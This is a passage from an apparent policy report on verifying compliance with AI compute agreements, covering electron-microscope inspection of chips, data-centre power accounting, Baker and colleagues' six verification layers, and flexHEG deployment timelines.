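One way to check that chips match their design is to photograph the circuits of samples, as Petrie proposes for embedded off-switches. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2022 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well this works on four chips of different generations. One team created ten mismatches between each chip and its design file by adding small circuit elements or replacing one kind with another, for a total of 40 mismatches among about 3.4 million elements. A second team had to find them without knowing where they were.

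The second team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer of circuitry, then photographed it with an electron microscope. Software aligned the photographs with the design file. It checked for additions by searching for electrical contacts where the file had only filler, and for replacements by comparing each element with a reference image of the kind the file listed there.

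| Size of chip features | Circuit elements | Mismatches found | False alarms | Time to take the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 mismatches. The three it missed were all replacements on the chip with the smallest features, where the images were less clear. Better microscopes and software could probably catch more. The false alarms are manageable because dust or debris caused many of them, and a person can check a few hundred suspicious spots.

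Leading AI chips are far larger than any of these four and have much finer features. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph an AI chip of 800 square millimetres. A guarantee processor could be small enough to photograph in a few days, and its designers could choose an older manufacturing process with features that are easier to see. This is a good reason to keep the security logic in a separate chip.

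Photographing a chip destroys it, so the inspectors would also have to rely on a sample. Suppose a maker has altered 1% of the guarantee processors in use, and the inspectors spot an altered one 70% of the time. They would have to examine about 430, chosen at random from customers' data centres, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each processor took 40 hours, ten microscopes could do this in about ten weeks. That would be expensive but possible, and the threat of it might deter a maker from altering many.

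Puschner and colleagues were looking for tampering by the factory, so they assumed that the design file could be trusted. But if Nvidia put a backdoor in the design file itself, the photographs would match the file and would not reveal the backdoor. To catch it, the inspectors would need a file that other people had reviewed, and so far only the open designs offer one.

### Checks at the data centre

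Regulators can learn quite a lot without trusting anything inside the chip. They can run their own location servers, although these still depend on the maker's firmware and certificates. They can also send inspectors, but getting access to data centres is difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspections could start immediately, and that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave.

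Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are doing, so the report suggests limiting the network instead of the chip. Engineers could connect 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing anyone's code. But the limit would have to be tight, because start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Ansari says no one has published an analysis of how tight it would need to be.

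Power use is another source of evidence that is difficult to fake without altering the equipment. It is most useful in compute accounting, where the operator declares what its chips have been doing and inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and complete. Inspectors might repeat random parts of a declared training run on a computer both sides trust, then use power readings to estimate the chips' total work.

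A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of that size takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the data centre could finish it in a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of the data centre's work, only 360,000 chip-hours a month remain, and a hidden run of the same size would take more than 19 months. But an operator with twenty such data centres could combine the unaccounted-for 5% from each and finish in about a month, if the training method worked across the distances between them.

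A dishonest chip maker could interfere even here, because inspectors need to know how much power a given job should use. If the maker overstated that figure by 10%, a customer could hide extra work inside the declared total. Inspectors could guard against this by buying some chips and measuring their power use, which is much easier than photographing their circuits.

### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

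Each of these checks has gaps, so Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. They argue that each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The table adds this report's judgement of whether each layer would still work if the chip maker were dishonest.

| Layer | What it provides | Weakness, according to Baker and colleagues | Would it work with a dishonest maker? |
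|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip has run | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing | No |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Mostly, if someone else makes the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors | Evidence that declared work matches the total | Needs separate computers that all sides trust | Mostly, if inspectors measure the chips themselves |
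| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal | Yes, if someone who knows will talk |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Yes, with the same condition |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Others can't easily confirm the findings | Yes, unless the agency's government wants the violation |

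Baker and colleagues count flexHEG as a kind of network tap. Nvidia also makes network equipment, including the cards that connect its GPUs to the rest of a data centre, so a tap inside one of those cards would need another supplier.

Five of the six layers could still work if the maker were dishonest, which is fairly strong evidence against the fourth premise, at least in principle. If each of the first three layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 87.5% of violations. If the maker disabled the first, the other two would still catch 75%, which might be enough to deter a customer that fears prosecution.

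Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be bypassed until research makes substantial progress, so early checks would depend mostly on people. The layers also mainly check what happens at data centres that inspectors know about. To find a secret one, governments would have to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on their intelligence services.

### How long new hardware would take

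Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to their leading designs. Older chips remain useful for the most advanced AI work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale, according to Epoch AI figures they cite. The full transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If Nvidia and its competitors began in January 2027, chips with flexHEG would displace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

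CNAS's estimate is similar because, according to Ansari, it adds four years after development for the chips to spread widely. These estimates are expert guesses, partly because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. They also assume that the makers want to help. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable attackers, warns that security features take years to develop. Customers that want them have to approach the maker while it is still planning the chip.

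Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. It is now too late for anything built into the chip itself to be ready by 2027.

Adding parts to existing servers would be quicker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version would take less than two years to design and test. A guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot or replace the network card. Amazon already replaces Nvidia's network card with its own in some Nvidia systems. But an owner can detach an added part more easily than a built-in one, and the maker's help would still matter. For instance, the security features of Nvidia's GPUs, when turned on, stop other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory. Nvidia would have to change those features before a plug-in guarantee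 processor could monitor what the GPU was working on.

The prototypes so far are partial. Petrie and Aarne describe one that measures a chip's power use in detail from outside the chip. In an April 2026 review, Ansari still counted flexHEG as a whole among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

### The chips already sold

A new design also does nothing about the chips that companies already own, which are equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Regulators could order owners to fit new parts, could register and inspect the chips, or could wait for them to become obsolete.

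Fitting new parts would be a big job, but possible. If there were 20 million physical chips, eight to a server, and each server took two hours, the work would take 2,500 people about a year. It would be harder to make sure owners didn't remove the parts afterwards. Some chips may be too insecure to fix, and Baker and colleagues think these might have to be replaced.

Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body keep a register of older chips and watch for anyone building up an unregistered stock. They expect the register could leave out gaming cards. A strict rule would also make unrestricted chips more valuable, so owners might keep them running longer than the 2.7-to-3.9-year figure suggests, and thieves and smugglers would have more reason to want them.

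Waiting works only for rules about the most advanced models. Training those models takes large numbers of the newest chips, so a stock of old chips gradually stops being a threat. But running a trained model takes far less hardware. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools let people run smaller versions of such models on ordinary computers, where nobody is monitoring them. No version of flexHEG would reach those machines, and Petrie and colleagues say it could govern only the models that need the most computing power.

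### Who would still have to be honest

If the AI chip, the guarantee processor and the keys belonged to different parties, Nvidia could no longer lift a rule by signing a file. It would need help from several key-holders, or have to build hardware that secretly bypassed the rule, which inspectors might later find.

The scheme would instead rely on the foundry and on overseers watching the factory, since the foundry would make the guarantee processors and perhaps the AI chips as well. The factory is also the best place to catch a maker that keeps chips for itself. If TSMC recorded making a million chips and the register contained 950,000, someone would have to explain the other 50,000. Some chips always fail their tests, though, and a maker could record good chips as failures and take them away, so the overseers would have to see the rejects destroyed.

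The people who review the designs, choose the samples and read the power meters would also have to be competent and honest. They would mostly check one another, which would make it harder than it is now for one corrupt person to defeat the scheme. The checks would also create more jobs to fill, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is already short of staff.

A willing government could impose nearly all of these safeguards by law on a private maker acting alone. It could order Nvidia to admit inspectors, accept another company's guarantee processor and give up sole control of its firmware. Far fewer of the safeguards would hold if the maker had its government's support. Petrie and colleagues concede that a country able to produce advanced chips could gradually leave any agreement by making new ones without flexHEG. The United States could also keep foreign inspectors out of a data centre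 in Texas. Other governments would then depend on their intelligence services to find out what was happening there, and on Taiwan and South Korea to stop supplying the parts.
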